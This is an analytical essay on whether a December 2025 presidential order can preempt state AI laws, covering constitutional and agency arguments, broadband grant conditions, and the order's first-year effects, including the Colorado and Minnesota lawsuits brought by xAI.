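Two of the GUARDRAILS Act's lead sponsors, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, also support a national law. On the day that Trahan proposed her floor, they joined Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, in releasing an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy said that it "leaves room for Utah and other states". Her support is notable because a Utah AI bill had died that year after the White House opposed it.

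Beyer had also worked with Trahan while her bill still contained the stricter preemption. In September, the two led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

Repeal would still matter if Congress passed a national law. The FRONTIER Act does not revoke the December order, and its savings clauses limit only what "this section" does to state law. The Justice Department could still sue over a state law that section 9(c) preserves, and the Commerce Department could still list that law and try to withhold broadband money from the state. A member of Congress who wants the savings clauses to protect states from federal pressure therefore has a reason to vote for the GUARDRAILS Act too.

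Those who want a federal ceiling could also consistently vote for repeal if they agree with Ted Lieu that overriding the states is a job for Congress. But they would lose the pressure the order puts on states during the years Congress may take to pass a national rule. Repeal conflicts more plainly with Blackburn's position, since she presented her bill as a way to write Trump's order into law.

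## Whether the order can override state laws

The December order can't override state laws by itself, and Senator Blackburn would have little need to write it into a statute if it could. Under the Supremacy Clause, a president's instructions to his own officials do not outrank state law. An order can displace state law if Congress delegated the power behind it, as the Supreme Court accepted in 1974 for an order on labour relations in the federal workforce. But Trump named no such power. The order's opening line in the Federal Register invokes only "the Constitution and the laws of the United States of America".

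The leading case on the limits of presidential power is *Youngstown* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War. The majority held that his power had to come from the Constitution or an act of Congress. Justices also gave weight to Congress having considered and rejected a power to seize factories five years earlier. Ropes & Gray similarly notes that Congress twice declined to preempt state AI laws in 2025, which could suggest that it does not want to stop the states. That inference is modest, because members had several reasons for opposing the moratorium.

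In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, Bullock (2025), who works at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, reads the order as instructions to make preemption easier later or to deter states from regulating AI. The White House's summary describes the AI Litigation Task Force as challenging "unconstitutional, preempted, or otherwise unlawful" state laws, which is narrower than the order's text and closer to what a court could accept.

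So the administration has to find an existing law that overrides the state's and persuade a judge that it does. A company can raise the issue as a defence when a state tries to penalise it, or sue state officials beforehand if it faces a credible threat of enforcement. One state can also sue another. The Justice Department has sued states before, over immigration laws in Texas and Iowa and a gun law in Missouri, but it must show that the state law injures the federal government. Ropes & Gray think judges may closely examine that claim, because Trump acknowledges in the order that no national AI standard exists. Andy Jung, the TechFreedom lawyer, is sympathetic to federal preemption but wrote for the Washington Legal Foundation that lawsuits "can only tackle one law at a time".

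### Burdens on interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred that states may not obstruct that commerce even where Congress has passed no law, a limit called the dormant commerce clause. At its core, it bans protectionism, so a state may not favour its own companies over those of other states. Few if any of the AI laws at issue do that.

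Trump complains that states regulate beyond their borders, but the Supreme Court had already made that argument much harder to win. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), farmers challenged a California law banning the sale of pork from farms that confine breeding pigs too tightly, wherever the farm is. California imports nearly all its pork, so the law mostly changed how farmers in other states kept their animals. The farmers lost, and all nine justices rejected the idea that such effects on other states make a law almost automatically invalid.

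The administration's better argument comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Under *Pike*, even a law that treats all companies alike is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz applied this test to state AI laws in September 2025, arguing that laws such as New York's RAISE Act are unlikely to make residents much safer. Bullock replies that this is a policy judgement with which New York's legislature disagreed. He adds that *Pike* concerned a requirement to pack Arizona cantaloupes in Arizona. The Court distinguished that requirement from laws about safety, which it has long accepted as a proper subject for state regulation.

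Bullock is probably right about the outcome, but *Ross* weakened *Pike* less than he suggests. Six justices kept the balancing test, and five thought the farmers had plausibly described a substantial burden. The farmers lost partly because one of those five, Amy Coney Barrett, did not think a court could weigh their costs against Californians' moral objection to cruelty. A company challenging an AI safety law could argue that its case is easier to weigh, since courts have compared safety benefits with costs before.

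The best precedent for such a company may be *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959). Illinois required trucks to have curved mudguards while Arkansas required straight ones, so no truck could legally drive through both states. The Supreme Court struck down the Illinois rule. An AI company would want to show a similar conflict between two states' laws, but CCIA, the trade group that warns of such conflicts, did not name one. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois are similar enough that one safety framework should largely satisfy all three.

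States could also reply, according to Ropes & Gray, that a company can change what its AI product does for users in one state without changing it elsewhere. That reply works for a rule that a chatbot must remind children to take breaks, but less well for a rule about how a developer builds a model, because developers do not train a separate model for each state. The commerce argument is therefore strongest against rules on development, which the White House also wants Congress to preempt.

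The AI company xAI used the commerce clause in its lawsuit against Colorado's 2024 law, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. When the Justice Department joined the case, it relied on equal protection instead.

### Disclosure as compelled speech

The order also singles out laws that may require companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Courts treat laws that compel speech much like laws that restrict it, with an exception for ordinary business disclosures. Under *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, a state may require a business to give purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not unduly burdensome. Outside that exception, the state faces a much stricter test and often fails it.

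The government's strongest precedent is probably *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required large social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. A federal appeals court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies express opinions on contested political questions. The Justice Department could argue that requiring a safety framework does the same to AI developers, who must state which catastrophic risks they take seriously and what they consider an adequate response.

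The states can reply that a framework describes the company's own product and practices, and that the company chooses its contents. Incident reports are even easier to defend, because whether someone stole a model is a question of fact. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three groups that campaign on digital rights, quote a Lawfare article on training data laws, which says that duties to disclose facts are easier to defend than duties to make "interpretive judgments", such as assessing a model for possible bias. By that standard, New York's requirement to summarize risk assessments is harder to defend than its requirement to report incidents within 72 hours.

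A broad version of this objection would also be a problem for Trump, because section 6 of his order tells the FCC to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard. The First Amendment limits the federal government as well as the states, so if California cannot require developers to report on catastrophic risk, the FCC cannot either.

Free-speech claims may have more success against laws that restrict what an AI system can produce. Minnesota bars anyone who controls a website, app or software from letting users "nudify" images of people with AI. Violators face penalties of up to $500,000. xAI, whose chatbot Grok can edit images, sued in July 2026, arguing that the law has no exceptions for consent, artistic expression or parody, and that it makes a platform liable whether or not the platform knew what a user was doing. Minnesota's lawyers answered that xAI's ban on such images has not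 stopped tens of thousands of users from making them.

The Justice Department filed a statement in the case on August 18, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*. It took no side on whether the judge should block the law, but it cited Trump's executive orders and argued that Minnesota goes further than Congress has. It suggested that the state law could cover, for example, an AI-generated picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. This may help xAI argue that the law restricts too much speech. But going further than Congress isn't enough for preemption, since a state may usually be stricter unless Congress has ruled that out.

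On September 4 the judge refused to block the law. In the passages that appear in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), the judge said that the state had an undisputed interest in curbing the images and that xAI had waited nearly three months to sue. A federal appeals court then sided with xAI and put the law on hold, CBS News reported in *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. The hold does not settle whether the law is constitutional, but xAI won it in a case it brought itself, under a constitutional right that repealing Trump's order would not affect.

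### Equal protection and unequal outcomes

The Fourteenth Amendment's equal protection clause bars states from treating people differently by race, and in most cases by sex, without a very strong justification. In the Colorado case, the Justice Department objected that the state required AI companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcome between groups and exempted some discrimination meant to advance diversity. Harmeet Dhillon, who heads the department's Civil Rights Division, said that laws making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology are illegal".

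A more careful version of her argument is that a company can reliably avoid unequal outcomes only by paying attention to race, so a state that punishes unequal outcomes pushes companies to treat people differently because of race. The argument has some support from *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which a Connecticut city threw out a promotion exam because the results would have favoured white firefighters. The city said it feared a lawsuit over the results. The Supreme Court held that this fear did not by itself excuse a decision based on race, and Justice Antonin Scalia warned in a separate opinion that the Court would one day have to decide whether laws against unequal outcomes are constitutional.

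States can reply that such laws are old and common. Federal law has restricted unequal outcomes in hiring since the 1970s, and the Supreme Court accepted a similar rule for housing in 2015, with limits meant to discourage quotas. An argument broad enough to defeat every state rule on unequal outcomes would threaten those federal rules too. Colorado's law also required only reasonable care, and only against discrimination that was already unlawful. A company could often have met that duty without sorting anyone by race, for example by finding and correcting model errors that fall mostly on one group.

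The objection to the diversity exemption is stronger, because that clause openly permitted some differences in treatment. But a court could strike down the exemption and leave the rest of the law in place. On the day the department intervened, Colorado agreed to pause the law. The state then replaced it, so neither argument got a full hearing while the law was on the books.

Cooper, Weaver and colleagues suggest in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the department's involvement could encourage challenges to other state AI laws. But this legal theory applies to few of them. Laws that require companies to report safety incidents, or to limit the time a child spends with a chatbot, do not push companies to treat racial groups differently.

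### Preemption by the Federal Trade Commission

An agency has only the powers that Congress gave it. The Supreme Court held in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) that an agency without such a grant "literally has no power to act", and so cannot override a state's law.

Section 5 of the FTC Act, which contains the ban on deception that the FTC enforces, does not mention preemption, so the administration has to argue that it displaces state law by implication. When the Federal Trade Commission announced its proposed policy statement, it said that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts" with the federal rules. Few lawyers would dispute that principle, but the conflict is hard to find. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation point out that the FTC did not identify any state law that requires a company to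 deceive people.

As in the hiring example, a company can usually obey both governments by telling its customers what it has changed. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's analysis, presents this as the states' likely answer. It also offers the FTC a better argument than the one the order suggests. The FTC might claim that a law like Colorado's obstructs Congress's goals by pressuring developers to adjust their models in ways that are hard to explain fully, which makes undisclosed distortion more likely.

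This argument is ingenious, but it reads a lot into a general ban on deception that Congress enacted in 1938. Ropes & Gray note that states have long enforced their own consumer laws alongside section 5, often together with the FTC. If Congress had meant the section to preempt state laws that might indirectly tempt a company to mislead someone, it is hard to see why so many of them remain in force. Bullock found no earlier instance of the FTC using its power over deception to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law.

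The document is also weak because it is a policy statement, which does not have the force of law even when an agency adopts it in final form. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's view that its labelling rules overrode state law. The three digital-rights groups cite the FCC, which issued a policy statement on internet freedom in 2005 and tried to enforce its principles against the cable company Comcast in 2008. A federal appeals court threw out the FCC's order against Comcast in 2010 because the agency had not tied it to any duty assigned by Congress.

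The groups expect a binding FTC rule to fail as well. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of vast economic and political significance, and section 5 does not mention the content of AI outputs.

They do accept that complying with a state law is no defence against a charge of breaking federal law. The FTC could therefore accuse a company of deceiving its customers even if the company had changed its model only to satisfy a state. The company might win, but federal investigations are expensive, so the company might prefer to do the minimum the state law requires or lobby the state to change the law.

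### Preemption by the Federal Communications Commission

Unlike the FTC, the FCC has an express power to preempt state laws, but that power covers telecommunications, not AI. Section 253 of the Communications Act lets the commission set aside state rules that prevent a company from providing a telecommunications service, such as a phone line. A language model is not a telecommunications service, and a state that makes AI developers publish safety frameworks is not preventing anyone from running a phone network.

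Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, has said that the commission was "taking a look" at whether the act gives it authority over AI. Lawrence Spiwak, a communications lawyer who strongly supports preempting state AI laws, concluded in a study that Bullock quotes that stretching the act this far would be "a Quixotic exercise in futility". Harold Feld of Public Knowledge, which opposes the administration's approach, essentially agrees. A court will probably read the act the same way, since people on both sides of the preemption debate do.

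President Biden's administration faced a similar problem when it wanted reports from frontier developers. Its Commerce Department controversially relied on a power to gather information under the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial readiness. Bullock knows of no comparable power that the FCC could use.

### Conditions on federal grants

Bullock thinks the funding conditions in section 5 are the part of the order most likely to affect state AI laws. Congress cannot order a state legislature to pass a law, but it can offer the state money to pass one. This answers part of Beyer's Tenth Amendment objection, because a state that is free to refuse the money keeps its powers.

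The Supreme Court set the main limits in two cases. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), it allowed Congress to withhold 5% of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), it ruled that Congress could not threaten to withhold all Medicaid funding from states that refused to expand the programme, which provides health coverage for people on low incomes. That funding made up more than a tenth of the average state's budget, and Chief Justice John Roberts called the threat "a gun to the head".

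| Requirement | The drinking age in *Dole* | The AI condition on BEAD money |
|---|---|---|
| Congress must make the condition clear | The highway statute set the age at 21 | The BEAD statute does not mention AI laws |
| The condition must relate to the purpose of the money | Differing drinking ages led young people to drive to other states to drink | Commerce must argue that differing AI laws threaten broadband |
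| The state must have a real choice | 5% of certain highway funds | All of a state's leftover BEAD money, but none of its construction money |

Bullock thinks a court might accept Matsui's charge of coercion, but this looks like the states' weakest argument. About $21 billion shared among 56 states and territories averages a one-time payment of $375 million each, while a typical state spends tens of billions of dollars every year. Losing the money would hurt a state, but far less than losing its Medicaid funding.

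The states have a better argument about the purpose of the money. Bullock finds it hard to imagine a realistic case in which transparency rules for AI companies would stop an internet provider from laying cable. The government can answer that AI services give people a reason to want fast connections. Courts have not usually demanded a close link, but the link in *Dole* was far more direct.

The administration's most serious problem is that Congress did not write this condition. *Dole* and *NFIB* were about what Congress may demand, whereas Trump wants to add a demand to a programme that Congress had already designed. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that he could not withhold grants from "sanctuary" cities and counties, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement, because Congress had not authorised him to. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island rejected a similar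 condition on transport grants, holding that the Department of Transportation had exceeded its powers, acted arbitrarily and violated the Constitution's Spending Clause. Bullock warned that the ruling might not survive an appeal.

### What the BEAD statute allows

The AI condition is lawful only if the BEAD statute already gives the Commerce Department the power to impose it. The order cites 47 U.S.C. 1702(e) and (f). Subsection (e) covers state applications and requires NTIA, the part of the department that runs BEAD, to decide whether a state's planned use of the money is permitted, is in the public interest and serves the act's purposes. Subsection (f) lists the permitted uses and also allows any other use that NTIA finds necessary to the programme's goals.

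The government would probably rely on the words "public interest". NTIA could argue that extra broadband money does less good in a state whose laws discourage companies from offering AI services over the network. The states would reply that the statute tells NTIA to judge how a state will use the money, not what other laws the state has. A plan to teach older residents to use the internet is just as useful whether or not the state makes AI companies report safety incidents. The open-ended item in subsection (f) does little to help the government, because it widens what states may spend the money on without giving NTIA a new reason to turn a state away.

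In June 2025 NTIA withdrew its approval for all non-deployment spending of the leftover money, in every state. The government's lawyers could also argue that if the agency may refuse every state, it may refuse some. But the power to decide that training programmes are a poor use of broadband money does not obviously let NTIA fund them only in states with AI laws the administration accepts. Congress also set a formula for dividing BEAD money among the states, and Bullock sees nothing in the statute that lets NTIA withhold a state's share for reasons unrelated to broadband.

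Trump added the phrase "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", conceding that the law may not allow everything he wants. If the statute gives NTIA no power to exclude a state over its AI laws, the instruction has no effect. The phrase also makes the order harder to challenge, since a judge can hardly strike down an instruction to withhold only what the law permits. In the 2018 case, the court held that a general promise to follow the law could not save an order that plainly told officials to withhold money. Here the limit is part of the instruction, so states would probably have to wait and challenge how NTIA carries it out.

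That challenge would be harder than the one in Rhode Island. Section 1702(o) exempts NTIA's BEAD decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that lets courts strike down arbitrary agency decisions. Under section 1702(n), a court must uphold a BEAD decision unless it resulted from something like corruption, fraud or misconduct. A state could argue that these protections do not cover a decision entirely outside NTIA's powers, but Bullock describes that as a narrow exception, so the condition could survive in court even if NTIA lacked the power to impose it. He gives the states "at least a decent chance" and concludes that no one knows for sure.

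The order's instruction on other discretionary grants is even harder to judge, because each programme has its own statute. The federal government gives state and local governments about $1 trillion a year, and more than a quarter of that is discretionary. Bullock expects most of the money to be safe, because Congress never contemplated using it to influence AI laws, but some statutes let an agency refuse a grant for almost any reason. A programme that pays for AI projects would also be much more closely connected to a state's AI laws than broadband is.

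### Pressure without a court ruling

The less legal force the order has, the less legal effect its repeal would have. If the GUARDRAILS Act passed, companies could still challenge state AI laws on constitutional grounds. They don't need the Justice Department to do so, and xAI started both the Colorado and the Minnesota cases. The biggest legal change would be to grants, because NTIA would no longer have instructions to tie broadband money to states' AI laws.

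But a state can give up a law it could have defended in court. Suppose NTIA withheld $300 million from a small state because of its law on chatbots. The state might win in court three years later. Until then, its legislators would have to explain to rural voters why there was no money for internet training, and they could probably end the dispute at any time by repealing the law. A legislature that had not yet passed its chatbot bill could drop it even more easily. The bill's sponsors therefore have a better case when they argue that the order pressures states than when they argue that it preempts state laws.

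The pressure would be greater on some states than on others. Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, whom Bullock quotes, argued about the 2025 moratorium that smaller conservative states with large rural populations need the broadband money, while California and New York can afford to refuse it and keep enforcing their laws. The order may therefore have the most influence over Republican states and the least over the states whose laws the White House most wants to stop.

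## What the order has done in its first year

The order's pressure on states depends on federal officials carrying out its instructions, and most were late in doing so during its first year. By early December 2026, there was no sign of the Commerce Department's list of onerous state AI laws or of an AI condition on broadband funding. The Justice Department had joined one lawsuit against a state and given its views in another.

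| Task | Due in 2026 | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department sets up the AI Litigation Task Force | January 10 | Done on January 9 |
| Commerce publishes its list of onerous state laws | March 11 | No official version has surfaced |
| Commerce issues its AI condition on leftover broadband money | March 11 | No sign of one |
| FTC issues a policy statement | March 11 | Proposal on July 1, apparently no final version |
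| FCC opens a proceeding on a disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Not due until the list appears |
| Agencies review their other grants | No deadline | No sign that any state lost money |
| White House advisers recommend a statute | No deadline | Done on March 20 |

The two finished tasks needed little legal authority. The attorney general can set up an office by memo, and did so on January 9, according to S&P Global. White House advisers can make recommendations to Congress freely. The late tasks are harder because an agency has to explain why federal law overrides a state law or why a state may be denied its funding, and may have to defend that explanation in court. In late April, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* called the late tasks "tough assignments on a tight timeline".

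### The missing list of state laws

On April 24, Axios reported that the three tasks due on March 11 were either unfinished or unannounced. A White House official promised more progress in the coming weeks and months. The Commerce Department did not reply to Axios's questions.

AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* contradicts this. It reports that the department published its evaluation on time, on March 11, and listed four laws as onerous, namely the Colorado AI Act, New York's RAISE Act, and two California laws, SB 53 and the law on training-data summaries. But the entry doesn't link to an official document. Axios is more believable, because its reporters were asking the department about the list six weeks after it had supposedly come out. An official finding against California and New York would also have been major news. Three of the four laws were obvious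 candidates (Trump had named Colorado's, and Axios had picked out RAISE and SB 53 in March), so the entry may be a prediction that someone wrote up as an event.

Because Commerce has not published a list, the funding condition in section 5(a) applies to no state, and the FCC's 90-day period for opening a proceeding has not begun. If Commerce had published the list on March 11, the FCC would have had to open its proceeding by June 9. The order does not stop the FCC from starting early, but its chairman would be proposing to preempt state laws that the administration had not yet identified.

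Lawsuits were also supposed to follow the list. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* described how Commerce would pick out laws and refer them to the Task Force. The Justice Department took legal action in Colorado without waiting for Commerce to do so.

Some of the delay may suit the administration. A state can't challenge a list that doesn't exist, and a legislator who doesn't know which laws will be on it has some reason to be careful with all of them. That uncertainty probably had the most effect in the first months of 2026, when many legislatures were in session and the March deadline was close. It is harder to sustain now that a year has passed and nothing has happened to the states that went ahead with AI laws.

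### Where the broadband money went

The leftover BEAD money, about $21 billion by the administration's figures, had been frozen for six months when Trump signed the order. States have been waiting since June 2025 for guidance on how they may use it.

States were still waiting for full guidance on the delayed broadband money at the end of September 2026. Arielle Roth, who heads NTIA, told a House subcommittee on June 30 that guidance would come "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026), which put the delayed money at about $20 billion. *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (Neenan, 2026) reported that NTIA announced one use on September 3. States would spend some of the money on another round of construction in rural places that the programme had not yet covered. NTIA left the other permitted uses for a later update.

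Four weeks later, six senators wrote to Roth and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to ask for the rest. The signers were three Democrats, an independent and two Republicans, Susan Collins of Maine and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana (Keith 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*).

No state appears to have lost money because of an AI law, and one could hardly have done so while NTIA was holding back non-construction spending everywhere. States with no AI laws were waiting for their training money just as California was. House Democrats warned in 2025 that the condition would "punish communities." A year later that had not happened, although residents who needed help getting online went without it anyway. The order may have lengthened the wait, since officials would have to settle the AI condition along with the rest of the guidance. But the freeze came before the order, and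 NTIA had many other questions to settle about $20 billion.

The September decision also makes the AI condition harder to apply. Section 5(a) covers non-deployment funds, and a state could argue that money for building networks is deployment money even if it comes from the savings. The Commerce Department could reply that the order was meant to cover those savings. Either way, the more money a state commits to construction, the less it has left for the training and support programmes that the condition most clearly covers.

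A dispute in California gives some idea of how a state might respond if the condition were imposed. On November 3 the state accepted $1.4 billion in BEAD construction money. Consumer advocates and telecoms lawyers had urged Governor Newsom to refuse it because they feared the administration's conditions would in effect nullify California's net neutrality law, which makes internet providers treat all traffic equally. Neenan (2026), in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*, reported that the state said when it accepted the money that it still wanted to enforce that law, along with rules requiring phone companies to serve everyone in their area.

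The reported dispute was not about AI, but the case shows that the administration is willing to attach conditions that threaten state laws to broadband grants. It also shows that a state has options besides giving up the money or the law. California took the money and disputed the conditions, and a large state with experienced lawyers could try the same with an AI condition.

### The FTC's proposed statement

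In April, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) spokesman told Axios that the commission's policy statement would come out "very soon". On July 1, sixteen weeks after the order's deadline, the FTC voted 2–0 to publish a proposal and ask for comments. This only partly carried out the order, which required the chairman to issue a statement.

On July 7, the Federal Register published the FTC's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). In the commission's view, a company can deceive consumers by steering its model's answers away from what they reasonably expect, whether it does so for its own ideological reasons or because a state law pushes it to.

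The commission cited Colorado's as an example of such a law, an awkward choice because Governor Polis had signed a replacement seven weeks earlier. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, noted that Colorado had already repealed the rules at the centre of the federal complaint. The commission knew about the change, since the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) refers to the state's "recently revised" act. The revision had removed the duty of care that Trump objected to and left mainly transparency rules. It is hard to see how requiring a company to tell someone that an automated tool influenced a decision would lead the company to falsify the tool's output.

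Under the proposal, a company also "may be able to avert potential deception" by being truthful about the aims of its model. This concession helps the states because it undercuts the commission's own claim of preemption. But the proposal attaches requirements to these disclosures, and sufficiently strict requirements could make the exception useless in practice.

The docket listed 40 comments by July 20, eleven days before the deadline. Several groups wanted the commission to withdraw the proposal altogether. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law asked for this in its *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), which eight other organisations signed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation made the same request on free-speech grounds, and its *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026) argued that the government may not "install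 itself as the arbiter of truth".

In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which represents low-income consumers, disputes the assumption that removing bias from a system makes it less accurate. Removing bias sometimes improves accuracy. Suppose a lender's model predicts that 20% of applicants from one neighbourhood will default, when only 10% of them do. Correcting that error makes the model more accurate as well as fairer. The commission's theory applies only when the predictions were right to begin with and the company distorted them.

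NCLC goes too far in saying that the FTC treats "any attempts" to deal with bias as ideological, because the agency's announcement is about undisclosed ideological aims. Still, a company that finds a gap between two groups often has to test its model to learn whether the model is wrong or the groups really differ. If the company fears an FTC investigation, it may be less willing to act on the results.

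The chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the comments would help the commission write a final policy. The commission does not appear to have issued one by early December. A final statement would mainly affect how far companies decide to go in complying with a state's AI laws.

### The Justice Department in court

The Justice Department took its first action against a state AI law in Colorado on April 24, more than three months after the Task Force was created. Its only other known filing in such a case was the August 18 statement in xAI's suit over Minnesota's ban on "nudification". The department does not appear to have started its own lawsuit against any state over AI.

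The Justice Department joined a lawsuit over Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law and filed its own complaint against the state, as Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* explains. It had already done so when the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), reported in June that the White House had given no indication of going to court against a state's AI law. The AP's statement is correct only if it refers to starting a case rather than joining one.

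The government can get into court more easily by joining a company's lawsuit, but the company chooses which law to challenge. Both of the department's filings were in cases that xAI brought, and one case concerned sexual images made without consent, which few politicians in either party want to defend. The federal government does not seem to have challenged the frontier AI laws in California and New York.

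In November 2026 the Justice Department announced another AI task force, separate from the one in the order. It will coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and act as the department's main link to a White House body called the Super Intelligence Force (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). The new task force's job is to pursue people who misuse AI, so its creation is not evidence that the campaign against state laws has grown.

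### The lawsuit against Colorado

Colorado's 2024 act was the only state law Trump named in the order, and the only major one a state has since abandoned. Besides the duty of care, it would have required developers and deployers to disclose certain information about systems designed for sensitive subjects, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on April 9, less than three months before the act was due to start. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) lists four grounds: free speech, interstate commerce, equal protection and due process, which among other things requires a law to be clear enough to follow. xAI's central complaint was that it would have to re-engineer its model's outputs to match views the state preferred.

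The Justice Department's case was narrower, relying on equal protection alone. According to Cooper and colleagues, the department objected to the duty to prevent unequal outcomes and to the exemption for diversity efforts.

On the day the department intervened, Colorado Attorney General Weiser joined the department and xAI in asking the court to suspend the case. Cole, in *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*, stresses that no court had ordered Weiser to stop enforcing the act, and reports that Chief Judge Daniel Domenico approved both the intervention and the suspension within hours.

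Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung set out the terms of the protection on April 27. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), the state could not investigate or penalise any violation that occurred up to 14 days after the court ruled on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would temporarily block the law. xAI had not yet filed that request. The company therefore got much of the benefit of an injunction without having to persuade a judge that it would probably win.

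The legislature then replaced the act before the court had decided any of the arguments, including those about equal protection and free speech. On May 14, twenty days after the department intervened, Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, which put off the start date to January 1, 2027.

The lawsuit's status since then is less clear. No ruling on the constitutional questions has come to light. The replacement law dropped the duty of care, the suit's main target, so xAI would probably have to rewrite its complaint to challenge the new law. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine thought in May that the suit could still delay the new law. As of early December, the law was less than a month from taking effect, and xAI would soon have to decide whether the narrower rules were worth fighting.

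### Why Colorado gave up its law

Colorado was already planning to change the law well before xAI or the Justice Department went to court, though AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* describes the replacement as a response to the concerns they had raised.

The act was due to take effect in February 2026. Technology companies objected to its cost and its likely effect on innovation, and Polis supported a delay. In August 2025 he called a special session of the legislature, which postponed the act to the end of June 2026 to leave time for revisions, as StateScoop reported. Trump signed his order four months later, in December. In March 2026 a working group that Polis had set up produced a new draft with substantial changes to the act. xAI sued the following month.

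So the order can't have caused the delay. The lawsuit can't have caused the draft, but the order could have influenced what the draft said, because by March everyone involved knew that Trump had singled out the act and that broadband money might be at stake. Ropes & Gray mentions both federal scrutiny and Polis's own doubts in explaining the change.

The department's intervention could also have made legislators move faster. StateScoop reported in late April that no legislator had introduced a bill based on the working group's draft, although the session would end in mid-May. Less than three weeks later, the state had a new law. But legislators often hurry at the end of a session, and this one ended six weeks before an act the governor disliked was due to take effect.

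Colorado legislators replaced the act even though the court had already frozen enforcement, which meant they no longer had to fix it before it took effect and could have waited until 2027. This suggests they weren't acting out of panic over the June date. They may have wanted to end the lawsuit, or enough of them may have agreed with Polis and the companies that the 2024 version was too broad.

Colorado would probably have narrowed the act even without the order. Industry and the governor had been pushing for that since at least the summer of 2025, and xAI could have sued either way. Federal pressure probably made opponents of the change less willing to hold out, and it may have affected how much of the original act survived. If legislators said they dropped the duty of care to avoid legal action by the Justice Department or to protect the state's broadband funding, that would be a good reason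 to give the order more credit.

### What other states did

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press in June that state legislators, Republicans among them, had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. In December the trade group CCIA, which wants a single national rulebook, published a review of the year. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) reports that nearly every state with a legislative session had introduced AI legislation. CCIA expects more in 2027. The group has an interest in making the patchwork look large, but its complaint that rules are "increasingly fragmented" is not what the order's supporters would have hoped to hear a year after the signing.

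Brennen counted 109 AI bills that had become law by July 1, 12 fewer than by the same date in 2025, a fall of about 10%. The order might have contributed, but such a small difference is weak evidence of its effect. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so fewer legislatures were meeting in 2026, which could also explain the fall. The count also stops before the Illinois act on frontier developers, which the governor signed on July 6, and California's Adam's Law, which followed in September.

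The content of the laws changed more than the number. The Associated Press found that legislators were moving away from broad rules, including attempts to hold developers accountable for biased systems, and writing narrower bills about particular uses of AI. Trump would welcome the retreat from broad rules, but the AP attributes it to governors who vetoed or otherwise derailed earlier bills they considered too hard on the industry. Newsom, for example, vetoed California's first frontier bill more than a year before the order.

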